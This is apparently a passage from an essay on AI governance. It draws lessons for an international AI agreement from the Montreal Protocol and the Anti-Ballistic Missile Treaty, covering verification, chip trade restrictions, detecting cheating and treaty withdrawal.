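Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Governments signed a general convention in 1985, shortly before scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The protocol met all of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's conditions reasonably well. It named particular chemicals and set dates for reducing them. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and scientists could measure them in the air. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join lost part of its market. Richer countries later paid poorer ones to switch.

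The original protocol required members only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments strengthened it from 1990 onwards as substitutes improved, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. Its growth is the best evidence that a partial agreement can become an effective one. The protocol also shows that monitoring can work without a world police force. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC. Other scientists traced them largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

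AI differs in two respects. Manufacturers could obey the protocol and stay in business by selling substitutes for CFCs, but an AI lab has no harmless substitute for being first. The ozone layer also thinned over decades, which left time to correct a weak agreement, and on Bostrom's view a vulnerability might leave no such time. AI negotiators could most easily copy the protocol's trade restrictions, for example by agreeing to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspection. That would work only while the members controlled most of the chip supply.

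The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a closer parallel to the labs' race, because two hostile powers each feared that the other would gain an advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 after about two and a half years of talks. It limited each side to two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. Each side could check the other's sites by satellite. If one broke the limit, the other could build its own defences or more missiles, so each could punish a violation without a court.

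In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived partly because an unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union little immediate advantage. But a secret AI training run might take only weeks, and its owner could immediately use the resulting model to speed up the next run. Inspectors for an AI treaty would therefore need to detect cheating much faster than the satellites had to.

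The 1972 treaty eased one pressure towards a first strike by limiting defences, but both sides kept adding warheads into the 1980s. The 2026 accord also covers only part of the competition, but it lacks the treaty's numerical limit, which each side could check by counting. A modest AI agreement with a countable limit, such as a cap on computation in declared data centres, might achieve more than a broad promise of human control.

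In 2002 the United States left the treaty after giving the required six months' notice, and no authority could stop it. If a country left an AI treaty on the same terms, its rivals would have six months to decide whether to restart their own training. They could use that time better if inspectors had already told them how many chips the departing country owned and how quickly it could start using them.
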